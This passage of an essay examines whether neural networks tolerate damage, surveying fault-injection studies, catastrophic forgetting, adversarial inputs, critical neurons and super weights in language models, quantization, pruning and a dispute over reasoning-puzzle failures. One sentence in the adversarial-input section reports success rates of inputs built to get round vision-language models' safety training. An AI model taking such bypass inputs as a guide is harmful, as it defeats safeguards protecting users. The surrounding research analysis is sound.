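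Networks that choose among categories did better, though not as well as the belief implied. In *Determining and improving the fault tolerance of multilayer perceptrons*, Emmerson and Damper (1993) damaged networks trained to recognise patterns and saw "some degree of graceful degradation". Adding hidden units made the networks slightly less tolerant of damage, contrary to what they had expected, until they used a technique they called augmentation to make the spare units protective.

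Results also varied with the type of fault. Carter, Rudolph and Nucci, in *Operational Fault Tolerance of CMAC Networks*, studied a design in which each input draws on a fixed number of stored weights. When they increased this number, the network became less sensitive to lost weights but more sensitive to weights stuck at their maximum value. Using more weights for each input makes each weight less important, but it also lets a faulty weight affect more answers. *Fault tolerance of neural associative memories* likewise reports that the tolerance of Hopfield-type memories depends heavily on the assumed fault and on what the network has stored.

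George Bolt asked the question in the title of his 1992 University of York thesis, *Fault tolerance in artificial neural networks: are neural networks inherently fault tolerant?* Most engineers who tested this answered no. *Limits to the fault-tolerance of a feedforward neural network with learning* (1990) concludes that a suitable learning scheme must produce the tolerance. In *Analysis of Fault Tolerance in Artificial Neural Networks*, Piuri (2001) found that learning alone could not mask faults completely.

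*A Theory of Fault-Tolerant Learning* (2024) still notes, in its survey of earlier work, that even a few faults can reduce accuracy significantly, and it lists extra copies of critical parts and altered training among the usual remedies. In the same paper, Wu, Wang and Grama prove that learning to tolerate random faults is equivalent to ordinary learning in a standard theory of how many examples a learner needs. If an adversary chooses the faults, a learner may need many more examples.

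### Why ordinary training leaves weak points

A network with 100 hidden units seems to have more than it needs to approximate a sine wave. Segee tested whether the extra units protected it against faults by repeatedly removing the least useful unit during training until 30 were left. The smaller network tolerated the loss of a weight about as well as the full one. The 70 removed units had contributed little to the output and had not served as backups either.

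The reason lies in what training rewards. Suppose that hidden unit j contributes cⱼ, its activity times its outgoing weight, to an output that should equal t. Ordinary training reduces

(t − Σⱼ cⱼ)²

which depends only on the sum of the contributions. If t is 1, ten contributions of 0.1 are perfect. So is a single contribution of 1, and so is a pair of 10 and −9. Losing the most important unit causes an error of 0.1 in the first case, 1 in the second and 10 in the third, but nothing in the formula favours the first arrangement. Two trained networks can therefore give identical answers and differ greatly in reliability, as *Fault-tolerance characteristics of neural networks* demonstrates.

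The main weakness in Segee's networks was large contributions that cancelled one another. Segee attributed them to a mismatch between the shape of each unit's response and that of the function to be learned. His evidence came from a second design, the radial basis function network, in which each hidden unit responds most strongly to inputs near its own centre. With 100 units whose responses had a width of 1, the error never exceeded the size of the sine wave, however many weights Segee removed. With a width of 4, losing one weight essentially ruined the answer.

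This result is hard to reconcile with the usual connectionist explanation. The published spacing of the centres implies that, for an input in the middle of the range, about 17 units respond at more than a third of their full strength when the width is 1, and about 66 do when the width is 4. The more widely distributed representation was more fragile because wide responses overlap so much that the network needs large opposing weights to produce a fine curve. Distributing an item over many units protects it only if their contributions mostly add together rather than cancel.

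### Training with faults

Carlo Séquin and Reed Clay proposed a remedy in 1990, which was to break the network during training. For each example, the procedure switches off a few hidden units chosen at random, corrects the weights of the rest, and then switches the missing units back on. If each unit is off with probability p, the average squared error becomes

(t − (1 − p)Σⱼ cⱼ)² + p(1 − p)Σⱼ cⱼ²

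The second term penalises concentration. The sum of squares is 0.1 for ten contributions of 0.1, 1 for a single contribution of 1, and 181 for the cancelling pair, so training now pushes the network strongly towards the even arrangement.

Segee tried this with up to 20 of the 100 units off at a time. In the ordinary network, the harm from the worst single loss fell at least tenfold. The radial basis function network lost nearly 10 per cent of its weights, in the most damaging order Segee could find, with essentially no harm. Removing some of its largest weights even improved its answers. This is because, with a fifth of the units off, the first term of the formula vanishes when the full set of contributions adds up to 1.25t. The intact network therefore overshoots, and a small loss brings it closer to the target. The method also reduced accuracy when nothing was broken, and in the ordinary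 network it did so even when only one unit failed at a time.

In *Nets with Unreliable Hidden Nodes Learn Error-Correcting Codes* (1992), Judd and Munro studied the representations that networks learn when their hidden units misfire during training. Each network used 30 hidden units to transmit which of eight inputs was active, and during training each hidden unit reversed its output with a probability of 0, 5, 10 or 30 per cent. Networks trained with more misfiring performed better when units misfired in the test. In similar networks with 16 inputs, the patterns for different inputs moved further apart as misfiring increased. Engineers space patterns apart in the same way to design codes that survive errors. Judd and Munro concluded that ordinary backpropagation does not space the patterns as well as it could.

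In one experiment, a network had six unreliable units in two groups of three, and one unit in each group could misfire at a time. The network learned to represent four items as 000000, 000111, 111000 and 111111. This is a two-bit code with three copies of each bit, an arrangement von Neumann had already analysed for conventional machines. A network trained with faults can therefore learn to store simple copies, so the resulting fault tolerance is not evidence that it stores information in a way a symbolic machine could not.

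Neti, Schneider and Young (1990) dealt with faults more directly, using nonlinear programming, a set of methods for finding the best solution under constraints, to make networks as fault-tolerant as possible. Segee reports that fault-tolerant networks often also respond better to new inputs. Randomly switching off units during training, known as dropout, later became a standard method because it improves those responses.

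For the argument about minds, the engineers' results imply that graceful degradation should be credited to a network's training rather than its architecture. Judd and Munro suggested that nervous systems might use a mechanism like theirs. If neurons misfire while an animal learns, its brain should come to tolerate misfiring, but an artificial network that learned with perfect parts would not be expected to. Graceful degradation in both would then show that both had learned under similar conditions, or that one had spare capacity for some other reason.

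### New learning as a kind of damage

A network can also forget what it has learned when none of its parts are damaged. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a network on the 17 single-digit addition facts that involve a one. Once it answered them all correctly, they trained it on the 17 facts that involve a two. After a single round of the new facts, the network could no longer answer the old ones correctly. Even its answers to 2 + 1 and 1 + 2, which were in both sets, got worse at first. McCloskey and Cohen called this catastrophic interference.

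McCloskey and Cohen compared a second network with people. In a 1959 experiment by Barnes and Underwood, volunteers learned to answer each of a list of cues with one word and then learned a different word for the same cues. After the same amount of practice on the second list, people still got about 50 per cent of the first list right, while the network got almost none. It tended to give the new answers when asked for the old ones. McCloskey and Cohen tried more hidden units, different learning rates, longer training on the first list and frozen weights, but none of these solved the problem. The network had no difficulty learning both lists together.

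Superposition explains the result. Take again an output unit that adds up its weighted inputs, and suppose that each item activates some of the hidden units fully and leaves the others silent. To correct an error e on a new item, training changes the weights from that item's active units. The answer to an old item then shifts by

e × (active units that the two items share) / (active units of the new item)

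The next table gives new calculations for 100 hidden units, where each item activates a random set and every active unit contributes equally.

| Active units per item | Input an item loses with one of its units | Shift in an old answer, as a share of e |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% | 50% |
| 10 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 20% | 5% |
| 1 (a separate unit for each item) | 100% | 0% |

The network that best withstands the loss of a unit is also the one most disrupted by new learning. Adding units does not help if each item still activates half of them, because two items then share half their active units. This fits what McCloskey and Cohen found, and Roger Ratcliff found the same with other networks in 1990. In 1991, Robert French proposed a compromise, "semi-distributed" representations with fewer active units per item. Losing one of those units does more damage, as the table's middle rows show.

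The same overlap had supplied some of the best evidence for distributed storage. When Hinton and Sejnowski retrained their damaged word network on some words, it recovered others too, because retraining moved the weights back toward values that had worked for all of them. A network learning new facts has no earlier set of weights that worked for both the old facts and the new, so corrections for the new facts disturb the old answers.

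People do forget, but seldom as abruptly as these networks, so connectionists had to explain the difference. In 1995 McClelland and colleagues proposed that the brain uses two memory systems. The hippocampus learns single events quickly, and the cortex learns slowly as the hippocampus replays old and recent events in mixed order. On this view, brains have a separate fast system because rapid learning in the cortex would interfere with older memories. McClelland and colleagues turned the networks' failure into a testable theory about anatomy, but they also conceded that a single network with superposed memories is a poor model of human learning.

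Later methods reduce interference without removing its cause. Some mix old examples, or imitations generated by the network, into the new training. In 2017, James Kirkpatrick and colleagues published a method that estimates how much each weight matters to an old task and makes the important ones harder to change. In 2025 and 2026, developers who train a language model further on a narrow body of text still have to keep it from losing other abilities, usually by including older material or by training a small set of added weights.

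### Input changes chosen to do harm

Noise tolerance has a similar limit. A network that recognises a picture through heavy random noise can fail on the same picture after an imperceptible change chosen to mislead it. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues started with a photograph that a network classed as a panda with 57.7 per cent confidence. They altered each value in the image by about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. The result looked the same to a person, but the network classed it as a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence.

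A unit with many inputs shows how this can happen. Suppose it has n inputs and weights of equal size w, some positive and some negative, and that every input changes by a small amount ε. If the directions of the changes are random, most of their effects cancel, and the unit's total input typically moves by

εw√n

If someone who knows the weights chooses each direction to push the same way, nothing cancels, and the total moves by

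εwn

A change chosen to line up with a unit's weights is √n times as effective as random noise of the same size, where n is the number of inputs to the unit. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so for a unit connected to all of them the factor is about 388. Tests with random noise are very unlikely to reveal this weakness, because noise almost never lines up with the weights by chance.

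Adding altered pictures to the training examples makes a network harder to fool but usually somewhat less accurate on normal ones, much as training with faults did. The weakness remains in current systems that combine vision and language. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, cite tests from 2025 in which inputs designed to get round a model's safety training succeeded 89 per cent of the time against LLaVA and 33 per cent against InstructBLIP. These rates show that inputs designed to cause failure can still succeed often, but they do not measure the panda effect, because such inputs need not be small changes.

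Hopfield's network can recover a whole memory from a partly wrong cue, and connectionists compared this with human recall. The comparison holds when the errors in the cue are random. But when errors are chosen to cause mistakes, image-recognition networks respond differently from people. This suggests that networks and people rely on different features of a picture, even when they classify it the same way.

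### Heads and layers a model can lose

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* points out that researchers have removed most of the attention heads from some models, and many whole attention layers from large language models, with little loss in performance. In 2019 Elena Voita and colleagues removed 38 of the 48 heads in the part of a translation model that reads the source text, and its score on a standard scale of 0 to 100 fell by only 0.15. Shwai He and colleagues later removed half the attention layers from the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2, and its performance dropped by 2.4 per cent.

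These figures come from attempts to make models smaller and faster, so the researchers looked for the parts that mattered least. They show that large models have much spare capacity, but not that a model would still work after losing the same number of heads or layers at random, let alone the most important ones.

### Three neurons and the capital of France

In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) searched for the parts that language models need most, testing 21 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights. They defined a neuron as one output value of a component within a layer, and removed it by setting that value to zero wherever it occurs. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

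In the search, the researchers first fed a model a 30-token Wikipedia passage, added random noise to the input 100 times, and ranked the neurons by how much their activity changed. They then zeroed neurons one by one in that order, keeping the earlier ones at zero, until perplexity had risen at least tenfold.

Every model failed after losing between 3 and 45 neurons. The median was five, and six models, including the largest, failed after losing only three. The same neurons were critical whatever the text or language, as long as the passage had more than about ten tokens, and they stayed critical after further training. Without these neurons, three models of about 70 billion weights each scored zero on all seven tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and other skills. Random guessing would have scored about 25 per cent on one of the tests, which is multiple choice with four options, so these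 models had stopped giving usable answers.

Qin and colleagues illustrate the collapse by asking "What is the capital of France?" of a 70-billion-weight version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained further. With one critical neuron zeroed, the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.738. With two zeroed, the probability fell to 0.457, but "Paris" still ranked first. With three, it fell to 0.000005, and 30,697 other tokens ranked higher. That is slightly less than "Paris" would have received if the model had spread its probability evenly over its vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens.

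For two smaller models, they zeroed every combination of the four critical neurons. The table gives the resulting perplexities.

| Critical neurons zeroed | Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| none | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| any one | 18.1 to 18.5 | 13.4 to 13.7 |
| any two | 19.0 to 19.7 | 13.9 to 14.2 |
| any three | 22.7 to 24.9 | 15.4 to 30.2 |
| all four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

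If removing each of the four neurons in the smaller model did independent damage, the effects would multiply, and removing all four would raise its perplexity to about 19.6. The measured perplexity is about 80,000 times higher. Qin and colleagues infer that the neurons form a tightly coupled circuit in which the remaining neurons can partly compensate when others are removed. A machine with four copies of a vital part would behave similarly, hardly changing until the last copy failed. The sudden collapse is therefore compatible with redundancy, but with redundancy confined to a handful of neurons rather than knowledge spread thinly over the whole network.

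As a control, Qin and colleagues zeroed up to 1,000 randomly chosen neurons, averaged ten trials, and saw perplexity rise gradually and modestly. They ran this control on only three models, each with about 70 billion weights. Removing up to 1,000 neurons according to two other rankings, by the size of their activity and by the effect of tiny changes on the model's error, also caused only modest harm. A researcher who had relied on either ranking would have concluded that these models were robust.

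Some of the claims need qualifying. "Collapse" means any rise in perplexity of tenfold or more. The model that took 45 neurons to collapse ended at a perplexity of 101, which is bad but far below the 10²¹ that one of Google's Gemma models reached. Qin and colleagues locate the weakness mainly in the down-projection, the last component of a feed-forward block, and call damage to the two earlier components mild. Yet zeroing the 1,000 top-ranked neurons in those earlier components raised the larger Llama's perplexity from 13 to 498, which exceeds their own threshold for collapse. They also repeated some tests with more precise arithmetic and got the same results, which rules out rounding errors. But the critical neurons may still matter because they carry unusually large values, which other researchers have found at fixed places in such models.

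### One weight, five neurons or 1,200

A year earlier, Mengxia Yu and colleagues had found "super weights", single numbers in the down-projection of an early layer. Deleting one such weight out of billions raised a model's perplexity about a thousandfold and reduced its accuracy on standard tests to the level of guessing. As a control, they deleted 7,000 other unusually large weights, some larger than the super weight, and accuracy fell by no more than a few percentage points. This control is stricter than deleting random weights because it shows that size alone does not make a weight critical.

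Disabling a neuron disables many weights at once. In a model with seven billion weights, each output of the down-projection receives signals through 11,008 weights, so zeroing four outputs disables about 44,000 weights, which is still less than one in 100,000 of the model's total.

Lu and colleagues extended the search to models that describe pictures. They tested LLaVA and InstructBLIP, whose language parts each have about seven billion weights. They gave the models photographs of ten kinds of object and zeroed neurons in order of estimated importance. In one component of the feed-forward blocks, LLaVA collapsed after losing the same five neurons for every kind of object. InstructBLIP collapsed after losing 1,200 for cars, the fewest for any kind of object, and 10,600 for trains. In the down-projection, LLaVA collapsed after losing four neurons and InstructBLIP after losing between 1,000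 and 14,400.

These numbers may overstate the difference between the two models. Lu and colleagues ranked LLaVA's neurons by activity alone, and InstructBLIP's by activity multiplied by the effect of small changes on the model's error. In Qin and colleagues' tests, rankings based on such small changes missed the critical neurons, so a better search might find a much smaller set in InstructBLIP. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee the smallest set, so their figures are upper limits on the number of neurons needed to break each model.

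How sudden the collapse looked also depended on what was measured, as it had for Hopfield's network and NETtalk. As LLaVA lost its first four neurons, its perplexity stayed level, but a score for how well its descriptions matched the pictures fell from 31 to 21. Unrelated pictures and texts typically score between 15 and 22, so the descriptions had become nearly worthless before perplexity jumped at the fifth neuron.

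Damage to the parts that handle vision had milder effects. Lu and colleagues had to zero between 17 and 30 per cent of the neurons in LLaVA's vision encoder, which analyses the picture, before the descriptions stopped matching. In the layer that passes the results to the language part, they had to zero between 61 and 97 per cent. Even then, the model could produce fluent sentences.

As a control, they repeatedly zeroed the same number of neurons in both models, chosen at random from those not on the critical list. They report a negligible effect but give no figures. For LLaVA, the control involved only four or five neurons, and zeroing so few at random would do no harm in almost any large network. The control is more informative for InstructBLIP, where it involved a thousand neurons or more.

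### Why both findings hold

Removing neurons at random rarely removes every member of a small critical set. Suppose a model fails only when it loses all three of its critical neurons. If each neuron has the same independent chance of being lost, the chance of losing all three is that chance cubed. The following figures are a new calculation.

| Neurons lost at random | Chance that all three critical neurons are among them |
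|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 8 |
| 79% | 1 in 2 |

Random damage will therefore degrade the model gradually as it removes ordinary neurons, and these losses will probably ruin the model before all three critical neurons are hit. Averaging over trials makes the curve even smoother. But an experimenter who knows which neurons are critical can ruin the same model by removing only those three.

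Random damage can disable a single super weight more easily, because it has no backup. A model that loses 1 per cent of its weights at random has a 1 per cent chance of losing its super weight. In a hundred trials, about 99 would show little damage and one would show a collapse, so reporting only the average would hide the most important result. Fault studies should report the worst trial as well as the typical one.

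Hopfield's theory had already allowed for some of this, since deleting the strongest half of the connections in his network does far more harm than deleting a random half. But importance varies smoothly across those connections, and removing a handful could not destroy every memory. Language models trained on trillions of tokens have developed a much more uneven structure. Rumelhart and McClelland's claim that performance has no single critical point therefore fails for these models, at least when someone chooses which parts to damage. Part of what they wrote about neurons still holds, because in the two small Llamas none of the critical neurons was essential on its own.

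It is harder to say whether this makes the models less like brains. Qin and colleagues see a parallel with the neuroscientist Yuri Arshavsky's 2001 proposal that a few highly influential neurons may be crucial to particular brain functions. Nobody has searched a human brain for its three most important neurons, and the death of neurons over a lifetime is closer to random loss than to targeted removal. At a larger scale, brains do have critical regions. A small stroke in the brainstem can leave a person in a coma, while a much larger one elsewhere may only weaken a limb.

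A fair comparison between brains and networks has to match the kind of damage. Scattered loss of brain cells corresponds best to random removal of a network's units, and the likeness holds for that kind of damage. A stroke damages a particular region, so it has no close equivalent in networks whose units have no positions. Researchers have results from removing a few chosen neurons in models, but almost no comparable results from people. Step 2 of the connectionist argument, that distributed networks degrade gracefully, is therefore secure only for random damage to networks with spare capacity.

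## Evidence from scale: size, training and partial success on hard tasks

Experiments since 2024 suggest that how well a neural network tolerates damage depends on how much it has learned for its size, how its training ended and which parts fail. If distributed storage were enough to make a network tolerate damage, today's language models, with their billions of connections, should tolerate it very well. Philosophers who defend connectionism today tend to argue from what these models can do.

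### Who still makes the argument

The old argument now appears by name mostly in restatements. In a blog post, *Imperfect patterns*, Coyne (2023) repeats the claim from the PDP volumes and adds that damage to one part of a network degrades its performance uniformly, without erasing any particular pattern. The addition is too strong even for the networks of the 1980s, in which most lesions harmed some items more than others.

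Rothschild (2026) writes in *The New Associationism* that the success of the connectionist programme "seems obvious", because connectionist systems now beat people at chess and Go, solve Mathematical Olympiad problems and write poetry. As late as 2002, a critic could still claim principled reasons why such models would never explain structured thinking.

Rothschild concludes only that if AI is a good model of human learning, then people probably also learn largely by gradually correcting errors. He concedes that AI systems need far more data than people do, use learning procedures with no known biological counterpart and fail in ways that people do not. The essay describes learning without referring to units and connections, so that the comparison does not depend on hardware. This avoids Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection that damage tolerance is a matter of implementation, but it also leaves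 out the likeness on which the older argument rested.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the form of the older argument to a different trait, modularity, which is the division of a system into specialised parts. It argues that if a feature of human cognition also emerges in systems shaped by different pressures, it may reflect a general principle of intelligent organisation. Connectionists of the 1980s had usually emphasised how much their networks could do without specialised parts.

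### Rounding the weights

Developers often shrink a trained language model by rounding its weights, for instance from 16 bits each to 3 or 4. Four bits allow only 16 different values. This rounding, called quantization, slightly damages every weight, so it resembles the noise that Sejnowski and Rosenberg added to NETtalk more than it resembles a stroke.

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, measured how this damage changes with scale. They trained 465 language models, most of them small, and fitted a formula for the increase in prediction error after rounding:

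δ = C × (Dᵃ / Nᵇ) × e^(−P/c)

Here D is the number of tokens in the training data, N the number of weights and P the number of bits left per weight. The constants C, a, b and c are fitted to the experimental results. Because a and b are similar, the damage depends mainly on D/N, the number of training tokens per weight. Rounding does less damage to a larger model trained on the same text, and more damage to a model of the same size trained on more text. If N and D both double, the damage stays about the same.

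"Scale" therefore covers two changes with opposite effects, and developers have not kept them in balance. A common rule for getting the most from a training budget is to use about 20 training tokens per weight, but the eight-billion-weight version of Llama 3 used about 2,000. Kumar and colleagues found that with enough tokens per weight, further training makes the rounded model worse even while the original improves. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reports the same trend in more than 1,500 rounded models.

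Other changes to the weights have a similar effect. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took copies of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, from different stages of its training and fine-tuned each one in the same way to follow instructions. The copy trained on 3 trillion tokens ended up about 2 per cent worse on several standard tests than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, although it had been better before fine-tuning. The researchers then trained much smaller models and added random noise to their weights. The same amount of noise raised perplexity more in models that had trained for longer.

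They did not find the decline in a model with seven billion weights trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That fits the idea that the decline depends on tokens per weight, since the larger model had only about 430 and OLMo-1B had about 3,000. The decline in OLMo-1B began at roughly 2,500 tokens per weight, which the larger model would reach only after about 17.5 trillion tokens. These data don't show whether it would decline at that point.

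### Spare capacity and step size

Kumar and colleagues suggest that longer training may compress more information into the weights, so that each disturbance destroys more. A standard approximation makes this more precise. If a trained model receives small, independent noise on every weight, its error rises on average by about

(σ²/2) × Σᵢ hᵢ

where σ² is the variance of the noise and hᵢ is the curvature for weight i, meaning how steeply the error climbs as that weight moves away from its best value. A weight that no prediction depends on has a curvature of zero, and noise on it costs nothing. Such weights are the network's spare capacity. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 weights have a curvature of 1 and the rest have none. If further training puts 800 of them to use in the same way, the same noise does four times as much harm. The approximation also accounts for the shape of the formula for rounding.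 Removing one bit doubles the gap between permitted values and quadruples the average squared rounding error, so the damage grows exponentially as bits disappear.

Hopfield's network also tolerates less damage as it stores more memories. But a language model does not simply add memories to a fixed store, and there is a serious alternative to explaining this by capacity.

During training, the learning rate sets the size of each change to the weights, and developers usually lower it towards the end. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, followed models with up to 32 billion weights through training. One of these, SmolLM3, has three billion weights and trained on about 10 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate. The damage from rounding rose early, hardly changed for the rest of that stage, and then jumped when the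 learning rate fell. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also trained models with 160 million weights on between 10 and 100 billion tokens, and rounding damaged all of them about equally once the learning rate had come down. They concluded that earlier researchers had mostly measured the effect of the learning rate and mistaken it for an effect of data. In their smallest models, with 70 million weights, the damage still grew with the amount of data, though more slowly than under the earlier training schedule.

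Curvature explains why the learning rate matters. In the simplest case, each training step multiplies a weight's distance from its best value by 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature. The distance shrinks only if h is below 2/η. Training with a high learning rate therefore cannot settle where the curvature is high, and halving the learning rate doubles the highest curvature at which training remains stable. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) found that models became more sensitive to noise as their learning rates fell. When SmolLM3's learning rate fell, its tendency to lose old abilities during further training also rose sharply. The study tested models with one to three billion weights, and its evidence for a causal link is, as the paper acknowledges, mainly correlational.

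Springer and colleagues had partly allowed for this in their small models by lowering the learning rate to zero in every run. But a longer run still spends more steps at low rates, so their result does not separate the two explanations. Both may be right, because a full network and a low learning rate can each raise curvature. Developers can also reduce the sensitivity directly by penalising it during training. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that such methods also reduce forgetting, much as switching off units during training protected the networks of the 1990s. In both cases, how much damage a network tolerates depends on its training as well as its architecture.

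### Do larger models repair themselves better?

A network can also survive damage because its remaining parts compensate. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured this compensation in six Pythia models trained on the same text in the same order. The models had to complete a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives a drink to someone. The correct answer is "Mary", and certain attention heads retrieve it from earlier in the sentence.

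In each model, Gupta and colleagues removed enough of these heads to reduce direct support for the correct name by a similar amount. They measured support in logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. They then compared the support removed with the actual drop in score, and repeated the test while preventing the main compensating heads from responding.

| Weights in model | Support removed | Score lost | Score lost without compensation |
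|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

The three smaller models recovered everything they had lost and did slightly better than before, which is why their numbers are negative. The three larger ones recovered only about a third to a half. Much of the smaller models' apparent backup came from heads that normally suppress a name that has already occurred, and that suppressed it less when the retrieval heads failed. The smallest model had about 1.1 logits of this suppression to lose, and the largest only 0.2.

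This result is compatible with the finding that rounding harms larger models less when the training data are the same. Gupta and colleagues compared models that had lost the same amount of support, but the same proportion of damage may remove less support from a larger model. Larger models in the aphasia studies also showed symptoms only after heavier damage. The evidence on repair covers one narrow task, and repair showed no steady trend with size when Gupta and colleagues removed half of all the heads at random.

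Studies of pruning, the removal of weights or larger parts to save money, show that removing the same share of weights can affect models very differently. In *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) removed the smallest 30 per cent of the weights from twelve public models with between 0.6 and 32 billion weights, and the resulting changes in error differed by a factor of about a hundred. In a separate set of Pythia models, error in mathematics and programming rose steeply once more than about a fifth of the weights were gone.

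Zhang and Lange (2026), in *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?*, pruned four models that turn requests into commands for household devices. Conventional models tolerated a little pruning and then deteriorated sharply, while mixture-of-experts models tolerated much more. The comparison covers too few models and too many pruning methods to isolate the effect of the design, but it does not support the idea that storage is safest when it is shared most evenly.

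How well a model tolerates pruning also depends on the task. *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (2026) reports that pruned models often do well on tasks that do not require generating text, but fail on tasks that do. Each generated token becomes part of the input for the next, so one error can lead to others. Losing a handful of critical neurons also ruins even the largest models that Qin and colleagues tested.

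### Noisy questions

Noise tolerance improves more consistently with size. *FLUKE* (2025) compares three versions of Llama 3.1 on altered arithmetic word problems. Its measure of lost robustness for spelling changes was 10 per cent in the model with eight billion weights and 2 per cent in those with 70 billion and 405 billion. For changes involving negation, the figures were 22, 17 and 18 per cent, in order of increasing size.

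Other studies also find large early gains followed by small ones. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) tests models on text split into unusual tokens. On mathematical problems in several languages, the relative loss in performance fell from 14.65 to 10.84 per cent as models grew, with most of the improvement between four and eight billion weights. In *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (2025), misleading changes to mathematical problems lowered Llama 3.1's score by about 16 points with eight billion weights and 11 with 70 billion. Pruned models struggled with the altered problems, while models with rounded weights were hardly affected.

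*NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) argues, as other critics do, that current models remain fragile under minor changes that do not trouble people. The figures partly support this claim about noise tolerance. Bigger models cope well with misspellings, but they may not cope with every small change that a reader would handle easily.

### Puzzles that grow harder

In June 2025, a dispute over task tolerance began when a group at Apple tested reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave them four kinds of puzzle whose difficulty could rise step by step:

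- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.
- In Checker Jumping, two rows of coloured pieces have to change places.
- In River Crossing, pairs of people cross by boat under rules about who may be together.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

A simulator checked every move, and each model made 25 attempts at each level of complexity. Accuracy fell gradually as the puzzles grew and then collapsed to almost zero. Near this point, the models also began to write shorter reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving the models the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi did not prevent the collapse. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models could not reason generally beyond a certain complexity. They called for more research on how such models manipulate symbols and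 cited *The Algebraic Mind* by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Marcus has long argued that networks trained on examples generalise unevenly and that minds also need machinery for handling symbols.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, objected to the test's design. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, yet models were marked as failing these puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, models sometimes stopped and wrote that they were doing so to keep the answer from getting too long. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves, nearly all the answers were correct, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

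Including impossible puzzles was plainly an error, but it does not explain why one model failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Hard limits on output length do not explain the main result either. Lawsen estimated that the models had room to write out solutions for 12 or 13 disks, but most models' accuracy collapsed before nine.

Scoring explains part of it. The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi with n disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and one wrong move spoils the answer. Suppose a model solves the five-disk puzzle 95 per cent of the time, making about one error per 600 moves, and that this error rate stays the same as disks are added. The table gives its chance of a perfect solution.

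| Disks | Moves | Perfect solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 95% |
| 7 | 127 | 81% |
| 8 | 255 | 66% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 18% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0.1% |

A constant rate of small slips therefore looks like a breakdown when only perfect answers count, just as Hopfield's network looks much more fragile when only perfect recall counts. But a constant slip rate doesn't fully explain the reported collapse, which was steeper than such a rate would produce. One model also made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but made its first error before move 50 with 12.

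The two sets of results are compatible. A model can write a program that uses the right method and still fail to carry out that method itself, move by move, for hundreds of moves, roughly as one would expect of a person without paper. The models did show a kind of poor task tolerance on Shojaee and colleagues' puzzles. A sensible partial answer would be a long run of correct moves or an explained stop, but the models often committed to an early mistake. Without results from people on the same puzzles, though, the collapse does not show that models and minds differ.

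The models in the dispute, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now several generations old, and no published rerun of the four puzzles on current models has settled it. Other results make a fixed barrier to long exact reasoning seem unlikely. AI systems have since produced formally verified work on the Navier–Stokes problem, and a formal proof must be correct at every step. However, these systems can run a proof checker and correct their mistakes, which the puzzle test did not allow.

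### Easy questions asked many times

Current models still make mistakes on questions that most people find simple. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 such questions, including how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. Each of 18 models answered every question six times, without tools. From these answers, Kelly and colleagues calculated the chance that a single answer is right and the chance that a model gets all four variants right four times each, which requires 16 correct answers in a row.

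| Model | Single answer right | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

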